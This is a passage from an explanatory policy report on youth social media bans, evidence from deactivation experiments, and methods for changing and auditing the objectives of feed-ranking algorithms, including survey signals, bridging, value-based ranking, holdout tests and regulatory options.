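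Enforcement also differs, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, because a shopkeeper can refuse to sell alcohol to a teenager, but a teenager can reach a social media platform from any device at any hour. They also contrast the ban with the decline of smoking, in which groups of friends quit together and the remaining smokers gradually moved to the edges of their social circles. In Australia, the teenagers who have stayed on social media seem to be the popular ones.

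The third premise needs one qualification. When a harm requires both a risky feed and a vulnerable user, keeping the user off the feed prevents that harm even though the feed is unchanged. A minimum age would completely solve the problem for a fourteen-year-old who stays off and is better able to cope at sixteen, but not for a sixteen-year-old who copes no better, or for adults.

### What happens when people give up social media

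The value of the delay depends on whether children are better off without social media. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning some people to give it up and others to keep using it. *'We cannot ban our way out of a youth mental health crisis'* (Neff Lind, 2026) describes a review by Neff Lind's team of all the experiments they could find on restriction and well-being. None of the experiments included anyone under 16. Among the studies of adults, 40 per cent found either no effect or a harmful one, such as greater loneliness.

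Most of the adult studies found some benefit, but in the largest experiments it was small. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate for four weeks and measured an improvement in well-being of 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In later experiments before the 2020 American election, Allcott and colleagues found that emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations in people who left Facebook for six weeks and by 0.04 in those who left Instagram, compared with people who left for only one week.

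These results could understate the benefit of a successful ban. The experiments take one person off a platform while her friends stay on it. The college students would have needed $55 to accept that situation. The participant gains time but loses company. If all her friends left too, she might still gain the time and lose much less company. The experiments could also overstate the benefit, since people who volunteer to give up social media may be those who most expect to feel better without it.

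Extending the results to thirteen-year-olds could mislead in either direction, because younger users may be more susceptible to the feed but may also depend more on it for friendship. In the Australian survey, teenagers who complied reported less pressure to check their phones and more quality time with family and friends, but also more boredom and more difficulty keeping up with friends.

A trial in Bradford should provide the first direct evidence. Born in Bradford, a long-running health research programme, planned to launch its IRL Trial in September 2026. The trial randomly assigns social media restrictions among 12- to 15-year-olds and measures their mental health, with results due in spring or summer 2027. A positive result would support limiting children's time on social media, but it would not show whether the benefit came from avoiding the ranking, sleeping more or seeing friends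 in person. A feed with a different ranking objective might provide some of the same benefit.

In an editorial on the Australian data, also summarized by BMJ Group, Purba warns against confusing a policy's effectiveness with its implementation. The same caution applies to Bradford, where a good result would show what restrictions do when they are followed, but Australia's experience shows how hard they are to enforce.

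### Do bans delay design reform or prepare for it?

Even if a minimum age corrects little by itself, it could make a real correction more or less likely. In *We are giving Big Tech what they want*, published in Internet Policy Review, Estelle Clements predicts that a ban will make one less likely. She calls a ban "an exhaustible resource". A government that uses it without a larger plan loses credibility when the ban fails, and in the meantime the false impression that children are protected reduces public pressure for further regulation. Companies also keep control because they run the age checks.

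In an October 2026 opinion piece described by Khaama Press, researchers danah boyd, Michal Luria and Aliya Bhatia argue that closing every loophole could backfire by making more people hand over identity documents and pushing young users towards less-moderated services. They say policymakers should concentrate on addictive design and data collection instead. Their argument about where governments should put their effort could be right even if bans do nothing to reduce pressure for reform.

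eSafety makes the opposite prediction, calling age restrictions and safer design "complementary measures". On this view, a ban builds the age checks that any child-specific design rule needs and shows that a government is willing to confront the companies. There is certainly public support to draw on. In a Pew Research Center survey published in July 2026, 56 per cent of American adults backed a ban for under-16s.

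Events in Australia fit the regulator's prediction slightly better than Clements's. Parliament passed the ban in November 2024, and the regulator later published figures showing that most children were still using the platforms. If that failure had used up the government's credibility, or if the public had felt reassured, the Digital Duty of Care Act should have stalled. Instead, Parliament increased the fines in September 2026 and passed the Act that November.

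However, the government had announced the duty of care in the same month that Parliament passed the ban, so the duty can't be credited to the ban. Someone who expects bans to displace reform could also point out that the duty took two years longer than the ban. The feed rule that finally passed is an opt-out, which leaves the ranking objective in place. There is no way to tell whether Parliament would have passed something stronger, or acted sooner, without the ban.

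The United Kingdom took the steps in the other order. It required companies to filter children's feeds from July 2025, then announced a ban in June 2026, when there was still no sign that children's exposure to harmful content had fallen. Companies had already introduced age checks, partly for the filters, and these could be used for the ban. Buckley (2026), in *How and Why to Fight Back Against Social Media Bans*, describes a similar sequence in the United States, where legislators first wanted age checks for adult material and later proposed to keep children off social media altogether.

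Age checks can also support rules on design. California's restrictions on personalised feeds depend on companies knowing who is a minor, and AB 1709 began as an account ban before legislators rewrote it as a rule about features. Political support for an age limit can evidently be redirected toward design rules. So far it has produced rules that switch off a feed for some users, but none that requires a better ranking objective.

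The British ban has not yet reduced the pressure on platforms over their feeds. Ofcom opened its investigation into TikTok a month after the ban was announced, and in October it proposed stricter treatment of depression and body-stigma content. A better test will come after the ban begins in spring 2027. The filtering duties will still cover 16- and 17-year-olds, who may keep their accounts, and any younger children who get past the age checks. If Ofcom and the government lose interest in what those teenagers are shown, Clements will have been right about Britain, the first country to regulate feeds.

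## How a ranking objective can be changed

Laws have so far limited who sees engagement-ranked feeds, or required platforms to filter those feeds or switch them off for some users, but they have not required a better ranking objective. Evidence on better ones comes from companies that changed their objectives and from researchers who reordered people's feeds.

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) set out much of what the companies have learned. They held a day-long workshop with 18 participants from large platforms, universities and a research institute, then searched for public evidence on each claim. Much of the evidence they found was in leaked Facebook documents. When they found none, the only support for a claim is the word of people from companies they do not name.

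### Reweighting engagement

The simplest change is to the weights in the value model, the formula that adds up a post's predicted likes, replies and other actions. In the earlier example, lowering the weight on replies moved the cousin's holiday photo above the stranger's sneer. A company needs no new data to do this. It can also favour kinds of engagement that take more effort. Workshop participants said that longer comments, bookmarks and new follows tend to be better signs that a user will keep coming back than quick likes are.

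But people also make an effort when they are angry. In 2018 Facebook began to rank for what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to reactions and comments. According to *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), which analysed posts on Facebook and Twitter, those about political opponents drew many comments and angry reactions, and the change "may have helped prioritize" hostile posts. Users also shared posts about the other side about twice as often as posts about their own. Because the analysis compares posts with one another, not feeds before and after the change, it shows which posts the new weights rewarded but not how much hostility they added.

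Facebook's own tests found little benefit to offset this. In a 2018 comparison, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5 per cent higher with the new ranking than with the old one. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and users who had gone six months without it.

The company later reversed parts of the change. Leaked internal documents show that it had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes, and that it then cut the weight on the angry reaction in steps, reaching zero in September 2020. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 it removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Both changes corrected for a particular kind of bad engagement, but the rest of the score was still largely predicted engagement.

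### Adding survey answers to the score

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. A company can ask users what they thought of a post and use their answers in ranking. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and Instagram has asked whether a video was entertaining or funny. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

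Only a small fraction of users see a question, and few posts get any answers at all. Engineers therefore train a model on the answers they have, and the model estimates how each user would answer about each candidate post. The estimate becomes another term in the value model:

score = engagement terms + s × predicted probability of answering "worth my time"

With the original weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, the cousin's photo scored 0.30 and the stranger's sneer scored 0.45. Suppose the model now predicts a 60 per cent chance that the user would call the photo worth her time, and a 30 per cent chance that she would say the same of the sneer.

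| Survey weight (s) | Cousin's photo | Stranger's sneer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Sneer |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.51 | Sneer |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Photo |

The sneer scores 0.15 higher than the photo on engagement, and the photo gains 0.30 × s on the sneer from the survey, so the two tie when the survey weight, s, is 0.5. A company that set s at 0.2 could truthfully say that its feed uses surveys, but the sneer would still rank above the photo.

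The weight also has to suit the accuracy of the predictions, which is usually low. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only 4 per cent of the variation in answers. A well-calibrated model with so little information keeps its estimates close to the average. If users say yes to 45 per cent of posts, the standard deviation is about 0.5 for the answers and about 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5) for the predictions. Most predictions then lie between 35 and 55 per cent. If the model gave the photo 50 per cent and the sneer 40, the photo would gain only 0.10 × s over the sneer, and the company would have to set s above 1.5 to put the photo first.

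Weak predictions can still improve a feed, because their errors partly cancel out over many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Surveys also have an advantage over likes and buttons because the company can choose at random whom to ask, whereas a small group of very active users produces most of the likes. People who ignore the question may still differ from those who answer. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others, and they suggested collecting more answers where it did badly.

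The wording of the question also affects the answers. Participants had often found large differences between asking "Does this post make you angry?" and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most users choose 4 or 5, so it is hard to tell a good post from an excellent one. A company can also test questions until it finds a harmless-sounding one that supports a demotion it already wanted. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way can still be true, but they are less useful as an independent check on the company.

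### YouTube's two changes of target

YouTube has changed its target twice. In 2012 it switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. A misleading title can attract a click but is less likely to keep someone watching for ten minutes. YouTube reported that clicks fell at first and that more users kept coming back in the long run.

Watch time is still a measure of engagement, however, and YouTube later began asking viewers what they thought of particular videos. One version of the survey had five options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Three of them were above "good", probably to spread out the favourable replies. The company trained a model on the answers to predict how every viewer would respond, and by 2019 its ranking used these predictions alongside predicted engagement.

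This history shows that a very large service can add a non-engagement signal and keep it for years. But YouTube itself is the source for most of this history, and the accounts that Cunningham and colleagues cite do not give the weight on predicted satisfaction. Without that weight, an outsider cannot tell how much the surveys changed the order of videos, as the two-post example shows.

### Quality ratings and approval across divides

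A post's quality rating is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their judgements, or a fixed rule such as a penalty for copied material. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. YouTube has lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Adding quality to the ranking objective changes the feed even for people who never answer a survey or press a button, but someone at the company has to define quality for all of them.

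Bridging-based ranking takes the judgement from users instead, and favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans see two posts. The first wins approval from 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans, and the second from 45 per cent of each. Average approval is 45 per cent for both posts. If the company multiplies the two approval rates instead of averaging them, the scores differ:

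- First post: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08
- Second post: 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20

Real systems measure agreement in different ways. X's Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts, favours notes supported by people on both sides of whatever most divides opinion about the post. CNetS, a research group at Indiana University, designed a feed algorithm that considers both the range of political views among the people who engage with a post and the emotional tone of their responses. Tone matters because Democrats and Republicans may both comment on a post to insult each other.

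Some evidence suggests that agreement of this kind indicates quality. In 2020 Facebook's researchers found that comments with politically diverse engagement tended to be more respectful and to attract less bullying. But the method corrects only for the divide it measures. Democrats and Republicans may enjoy extreme dieting videos equally, so a ranking that bridged political differences could leave those videos at the top of a teenager's feed.

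### Ranking by users' own values

Language models make it possible to rank posts by the values they express, with weights that each user sets. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 19 values as the recent audit of X, including caring, achievement and tradition. GPT-4o, a language model, scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the post's total score is the weighted sum. If a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and every other value to 0, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for achievement gets (1 × 5) + (−0.5 × 2) = 4. The formula does not include predicted engagement, although X's own ranking had already chosen the posts.

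In the first experiment, 141 American adults compared two versions of their own X feed, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other in X's order. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. The resulting feed became harder to recognise as they changed more values at once, though this effect levelled off. The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means an identical order.

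These experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed built on their values, not whether they would use it for months or be better off with it. *Alexandria* (2025) is a similar system with a larger library of values. In a supplementary test, language models acting as judges identified its value-ranked feed 71.3 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because language models had also labelled the posts.

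The labels are also a problem because, as *Whose Values?* (2025) points out, people with different backgrounds can reasonably see different values in the same post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings were slightly closer to the average human rating than an individual person's ratings were. But even if the model matches the average closely, a user who reads posts differently will still get a feed that seems wrong to her.

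Someone also has to choose which values everyone's feed should promote, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise the danger that a company or government could impose its own. They reply that engagement ranking already promotes some values over others, notably novelty and enjoyment. A company that keeps its present weights is therefore also choosing values, though it usually does not say so.

Letting users decide what their feeds prioritize answers part of this objection. But ranking by stated preferences narrowed the range of political views in the feeds that Milli and colleagues tested. Some teenagers would also ask for videos that harm them, so a feed for minors would need some limits that the user cannot change.

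Most people would also never use the sliders. On most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few per cent of users changed any ranking control. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Whoever sets the defaults will therefore choose the weights for most users.

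Companies can still learn from the few users who do use controls. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used it to predict what others would dislike. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

### Experiments on hostile and political posts

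Researchers outside the companies have tested other rankings with browser extensions that reorder a feed before it appears on the screen. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign. *Science* published the final version in November 2025.

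The 1,256 participants were adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and support for undemocratic practices, and marked posts that expressed at least four. Marked posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw before the change. Participants' feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next week, the extension pushed marked posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept X's order.

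People whose feeds ranked the marked posts lower saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. Afterwards they rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more of the posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, the group with fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (5 points on a 100-point scale) and less sadness (nearly 4 points). These differences had disappeared by the final survey. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, a psychologist who did not take part in the study notes that the effect on attitudes might also fade over time or grow.

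*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* gives a partial answer. It tested five rankings between September 2024 and February 2025, using a browser extension that altered adults' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The outcome in the table combines participants' feelings about the two parties with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other party.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in hostility between parties (standard deviations) |
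|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, outrage and similar posts | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
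| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, the average reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compares this fall with the gap's growth of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States in recent decades. The effect is small for six months of altered feeds, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The effects might also be larger if a company changed the ranking for everyone, because people who post for an audience would adapt to what the feed favoured.

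Participants reported slightly worse experiences on average with the altered feeds, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Bad news can be upsetting, and these rankings may have displaced posts from people whom participants wanted to hear from. A ranking that makes people less hostile to their opponents can therefore make the feed less pleasant.

Browser extensions mostly rearrange posts that a platform has already selected for engagement. An experiment on Bluesky avoided this limitation because the service lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 politically affiliated American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another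 showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

Brady's team found that the engagement feed showed users roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. The third feed consistently showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

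### The cost in engagement

A company will want to know whether moving hostile posts down the feed makes people leave. Piccardi and colleagues reported in a 2024 draft that it had no significant effect on time spent or on the rate of likes and reposts. But according to The Decoder's account of the published version, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people who saw the reranked feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog's account adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Together, these accounts suggest that the loss of engagement is small, and that whether a week-long experiment detects it depends on how researchers measure it.

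The five rankings in the six-month experiment cut active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* concludes that healthier rankings need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. His objection is fair, and even on X one of the rankings, Diverse Approval, reduced active time. Still, the losses were small. By comparison, users who switched to chronological feeds in 2020 spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months.

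The Bluesky experiment provides less evidence about this drawback. It required participants to log in twice a day, so it could not measure how many would otherwise have stopped logging in.

An early loss may also turn into a gain. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group without the change. Facebook saw the reverse when it removed many quality terms from the ranking used for a random group of users. After a month, that group viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. Both cases suggest that the usual test period is too short, though they are only two cases, and companies may be more willing to describe changes that worked.

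Companies typically test a new feature for a week or two before launch and often judge it by clicks and posts viewed. Engineers using that test would probably have rejected YouTube's change. They could also add a survey term to the formula and choose whichever weight produced the most clicks, which would turn the survey into another tool for raising engagement. A company that wants to change its objective therefore has to change both the formula and how it judges new versions.

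Platforms can instead judge ranking weights by long-term retention, which measures whether people keep choosing to use the service. Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with retention, though Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence for this. Finding the best weights is also difficult. Trying just three values for each of X's fifteen predicted actions would produce more than 14 million combinations, and each would need a large test lasting months. Companies can learn from past behaviour instead, but frequent users differ from occasional ones in ways unrelated to the ranking.

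Retention is also an imperfect measure of what is good for people. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that people may keep returning to a feed that serves them much worse than another would, or even harms them. Retention is probably a better target than clicks, but a company would still need to ask people whether they are glad they came back.

Some companies will not voluntarily adopt a better feed if it costs them money even in the long run. Jason Burton and colleagues tested alternative rankings in an online experiment and suggest that regulation may be necessary for this reason, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*.

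### How people game a new target

People who want an audience adapt to whatever a feed rewards. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of its most popular pages and groups for American Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already attracted a lot of engagement elsewhere.

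People would find new ways to manipulate a new objective. If a language model scored posts higher for expressing caring, sellers could add a tender sentence to an advertisement. Under bridging, fake supporters could raise a post's score. In the earlier example, suppose 100 Republicans see the post that only 10 per cent of them approve of. If its backers create 100 false Republican accounts that all approve, apparent Republican approval rises to 55 per cent (110 out of 200). The score rises from 0.08 to 0.44, well above the 0.20 of the post that both sides genuinely liked. Users also misuse negative controls, for instance by reporting posts they merely disagree with.

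Companies can limit manipulation by capping how much any group of reports counts and by giving less weight to accounts that have abused the controls before. Surveys are harder to manipulate than public reactions when the company chooses respondents at random, because the author of a post cannot easily recruit the people who will answer.

Surveys also help the company notice when accounts are exploiting its predictor. Suppose the predictor gives family photos high scores because people value them, and spam accounts respond by posting stolen ones. Viewers who recognise the trick will say the photos were not worth their time, and engineers can retrain the predictor on those answers. A system that ranks only by clicks lacks this correction, because it counts a misled viewer's click the same as any other. The correction works only if the company keeps surveying viewers and they recognise the trick.

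Cunningham and colleagues consider wider use of surveys and better measures of quality the most promising near-term changes. Using both makes the ranking harder to game, since a stolen photo that fools surveyed viewers may still fail a check for copied material. The risk of gaming is a reason to keep revising a new objective, but it is little reason to prefer engagement ranking, which can also be gamed.

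### Almost no evidence on minors

The experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues admitted only people aged 18 or over, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge recruited adults. Most of these studies also measured political attitudes, which are not the main reason governments want to protect children from feeds. A ranking that makes an adult less hostile to Republicans might not help a fourteen-year-old who watches dieting videos late at night.

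Applying the methods to teenagers without first testing them on that age group would be risky. A survey predictor trained mostly on adults may be wrong about what thirteen-year-olds value, and they may value things they later regret. The researchers' main tool, the browser extension, is also a poor fit because it does not work inside phone apps. Piccardi's team is exploring a version that would, but describes it as technically more difficult.

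Trials on minors would be more useful if they measured specific experiences. Ranking changes usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, too little for most experiments to detect. They have a much larger effect on what people report seeing. One platform at the workshop said it was possible to reduce teenagers' unwanted contact with strangers but quite difficult to raise their general wellbeing.

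A trial should also report separately on the teenagers who see the most harmful material. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 teenagers see one harmful video a day and the other 50 see twenty, an average of 1.95. A new ranking that halved exposure for the 50 would lower the average to 1.45, and one that halved it only for the other 950 would lower it to about 1.48. The averages are nearly the same, but only the first ranking would help the teenagers most at risk. YouTube's researchers have described a recommender designed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 per cent of users most exposed to it.

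## How a law could require and verify a different objective

Some companies will keep ranking for engagement unless a law stops them. Such a law would have to describe the objective it required and give a regulator a way to check that a company had adopted it. Checking is harder, because outsiders see only the posts a ranking system shows.

### The European guidelines for minors

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), which date from July of that year, interpret this duty. In the part on recommender systems, the Commission separates two kinds of evidence about what a minor wants:

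- Implicit engagement-based signals come from activity on the platform, such as viewing time and click-through rates. A platform should rely on them only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests.
- Explicit user-provided signals include topics the minor has deliberately chosen, survey answers, reports and feedback such as "show me less". A platform should give these priority.

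The Commission favours a feed ranked by survey answers and expects a company to justify one ranked by watch time. This is closer to a rule about objectives than anything in the California or New York feed laws, which do not distinguish between the two.

The wording still gives companies a lot of discretion. Explicit signals also include "interactions that indicate users' explicit preferences", which probably covers a like and might cover an angry reply. X could drop its small weight on viewing time and argue that most of what remained in its formula was explicit. The Commission also doesn't specify how much priority explicit signals must get. A platform could ask a girl to pick her favourite topics and, if she picked cooking, show her the cooking videos she would watch longest. Whether that is acceptable depends on the platform's own assessment of her interests.

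The guidelines do not bind companies directly, so to penalise a platform for ranking a minor's feed by watch time, the European Commission would have to establish a breach of Article 28 itself. The Commission has committed to using the guidelines as a benchmark when it judges compliance with that article, but following them does not guarantee compliance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), from the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, uses "must" in its summary of the passage on signals, where the original uses "should".

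### "Better Feeds" and the American laws

The most detailed proposal for changing the objective is the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), which recommender-system researchers and policy experts wrote for legislators and product designers. *Better Feeds* recommends that feeds serve "long-term user value", which it defines as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Finding out what those are requires data other than engagement, such as surveys.

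Under the proposals, minors would get a feed optimized for long-term value by default. Platforms would publish the internal metrics they use to assess the teams that design their recommender systems. They would also run holdout experiments, keeping a random group of users on an older version of the feed for at least 12 months at a time. The public would see the aggregate results, and an independent auditor would check them.

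*Better Feeds* has no legal force. In March 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute was still drafting language that legislators could put into bills. California has since passed AB 1709, but neither that law nor SB 976 specifies an objective that a company could adopt to keep personalising a minor's feed.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the state attorneys general lets users under 18 switch to a non-personalised, chronological feed. EPIC says parents can make that feed the default and that most of the settlement's requirements closely follow obligations already in state laws.

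These terms make it easier to leave the ranked feed but do not set a new objective for it. The California Attorney General describes the alternative feed as one without an algorithm meant to keep teenagers "endlessly scrolling", so teenagers who don't switch may still have a feed meant to do that. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law objects that the agreement relies on parental controls and does not confront the default algorithms.

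The enforcement terms are more promising. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that courts will be able to enforce the agreement once they enter it as consent judgments. An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and the states, will have access to staff, raw data and internal documents for five years. The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. An auditor with this much access could check a ranking objective if a future agreement set one.

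### What a company would disclose

A company could begin by disclosing the weights in its value model. The weights alone can be misleading, because a term's influence also depends on how much its predictions vary from post to post. Suppose the engagement part of the score typically varies by 0.30 and the predicted chance of a "worth my time" survey answer by 0.10. With a weight of 1, the survey term would have a third of the influence of engagement, and it would need a weight of 3 to have equal influence. An auditor can test the survey term's influence by rescoring past feeds without it. If 33 of the 35 posts in a typical feed stay the same, the term makes little difference.

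The auditor also needs to know the training targets, the records each model learns from. A model that engineers call "satisfaction" might have learned from survey answers, or from records of which videos people finish. In the second case, the formula would seem to include a signal other than engagement but would only be counting watch time twice.

Launch metrics are the measures a company uses to decide whether to release a new version, and outsiders rarely see them. One alleged example comes from the case against Meta, in which the states said the company had estimated that hiding like counts would cost it 1 per cent of its advertising revenue, and had then declined to hide them by default. Meta denied the states' claims, and Platformer, which reports the allegation, notes that the company has long called its study of hidden likes inconclusive. Like counts are part of the interface, but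 a company can also reject a ranking change because it would reduce revenue, and its published formula would not reveal this.

### What an auditor would measure

The auditor would then compare the holdout group with everyone else. Useful measures include time spent, return visits, reports of particular harmful experiences, and users' answers to a question such as whether their last visit was worth their time. The auditor should choose the question and the people who receive it, since a company could otherwise look for a question that produced favorable answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also wants platforms to measure harm to at-risk groups, whose experience an average can hide.

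Twelve months is a sensible minimum for a holdout, because the early effect of a ranking change can later reverse, as it did at YouTube and Facebook. A long holdout also captures the combined effect of many small changes that looked harmless one at a time.

The groups have to be large. If 45 per cent of the holdout group call their last visit worthwhile, an auditor needs about 9,700 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 47 per cent in the other group. Testing on minors also raises an ethical problem, because a holdout leaves some children on a feed that the regulator believes is worse. The company could keep that group no larger than the test requires and end the experiment early if reports of harm diverged between the groups.

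Even a good holdout, which measures what happened to users, can't fully establish what the company was trying to do. A change made to raise watch time might also please users by accident. To identify the objective, the auditor has to look at changes that improved one measure and worsened another, and see which ones the company launched.

### An example of a change on paper

Suppose a video service announces in January that it will rank videos by predicted satisfaction, based on user surveys, as well as engagement. It publishes the new formula, which gives satisfaction enough weight to affect the ranking. A holdout group stays on the old version. The share of users who call their visits worthwhile rises from 45 to 46 per cent, and time spent falls by 1 per cent. The company tests five more changes during the year, none of which alters the formula.

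| Change tested | Time spent | Users who call the visit worthwhile | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate predictor | +2.0% | +0.5 points | Launched |
| More strangers' videos among the candidates | +1.5% | −1.0 points | Launched |
| Old viral videos allowed back into the feed | +1.0% | −0.8 points | Launched |
| Limit on consecutive videos about one subject | −1.0% | +1.5 points | Rejected |
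| Fewer videos from accounts that post constantly | −0.8% | +1.2 points | Rejected |

If the effects are additive, users at the end of the year spend 3.5 per cent more time on the service than the holdout group, and 44.7 per cent of them call their visits worthwhile, compared with 45 per cent of the holdout group. The company still uses the formula it announced, so an inspector who checked only the formula would find nothing wrong.

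With 10,000 answers from each group, the auditor would estimate the difference in satisfaction at −0.3 points, give or take 1.4. That is too uncertain to show that users are worse off, but it does rule out the improvement the company could have made by launching the three changes that raised satisfaction. With those changes, satisfaction would have reached 49.2 per cent, and time spent would have been only 0.8 per cent below the holdout group's.

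The launch decisions reveal more about the company's objective. The better predictor improved both measures, so the company would have launched it under either objective. The other four changes required a choice between the two measures, and the company chose more time spent each time. Coin tosses would produce that result 1 time in 16, but a large platform tests enough changes in a year to make a pattern clear.

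The opposite pattern would be good evidence that the objective had changed. The company would usually launch changes that users valued even when they somewhat reduced viewing time, and after a year users would rate their visits more highly than the holdout group did. A law could bar companies from launching any ranking change for minors that raises time spent but lowers the survey result by more than a set margin. Companies might respond by bundling a change that users dislike with one they like, so the auditor would need to see a separate test of each.

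### Objections to regulating the objective

One objection is that the state would be choosing what people see. In its complaint against SB 976, Meta (2025) argues that California's feed restrictions unconstitutionally prevent it from curating posts for 13- to 17-year-olds. A law that set an objective might be more vulnerable to this argument, because legislators would be preferring one aim of curation to another. But if the objective depends on users' own answers, the state does not pick the topics, and a teenager who values football videos gets them. This reply is weaker if the law requires "quality" or a child's "best interests", because someone other than the child then has to define those terms.

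A duty only to measure and report would intrude less, but it could also fail in court. California's AB 587 made platforms report on how they moderate content. After an appeals court ruled against much of it, the state conceded that several provisions violated the First Amendment and paid X $345,576 towards its legal costs (Goldman 2025, *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*). A duty to report weights and test results may be easier to defend because they are facts about how a product works, but companies would probably challenge it.

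Companies can also say that their formulas are trade secrets. But X has published its weights and still runs a large feed, and a rival could do little with them without X's predictor and its records of user behaviour. A better reason for secrecy is that people who know the weights can manipulate the ranking by tailoring posts to them. A confidential audit avoids this problem but requires the public to trust the auditor. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the Meta audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. JURIST reports, however, that there will be public summaries. Aggregate holdout results, which *Better Feeds* would make public, reveal neither code nor weights.

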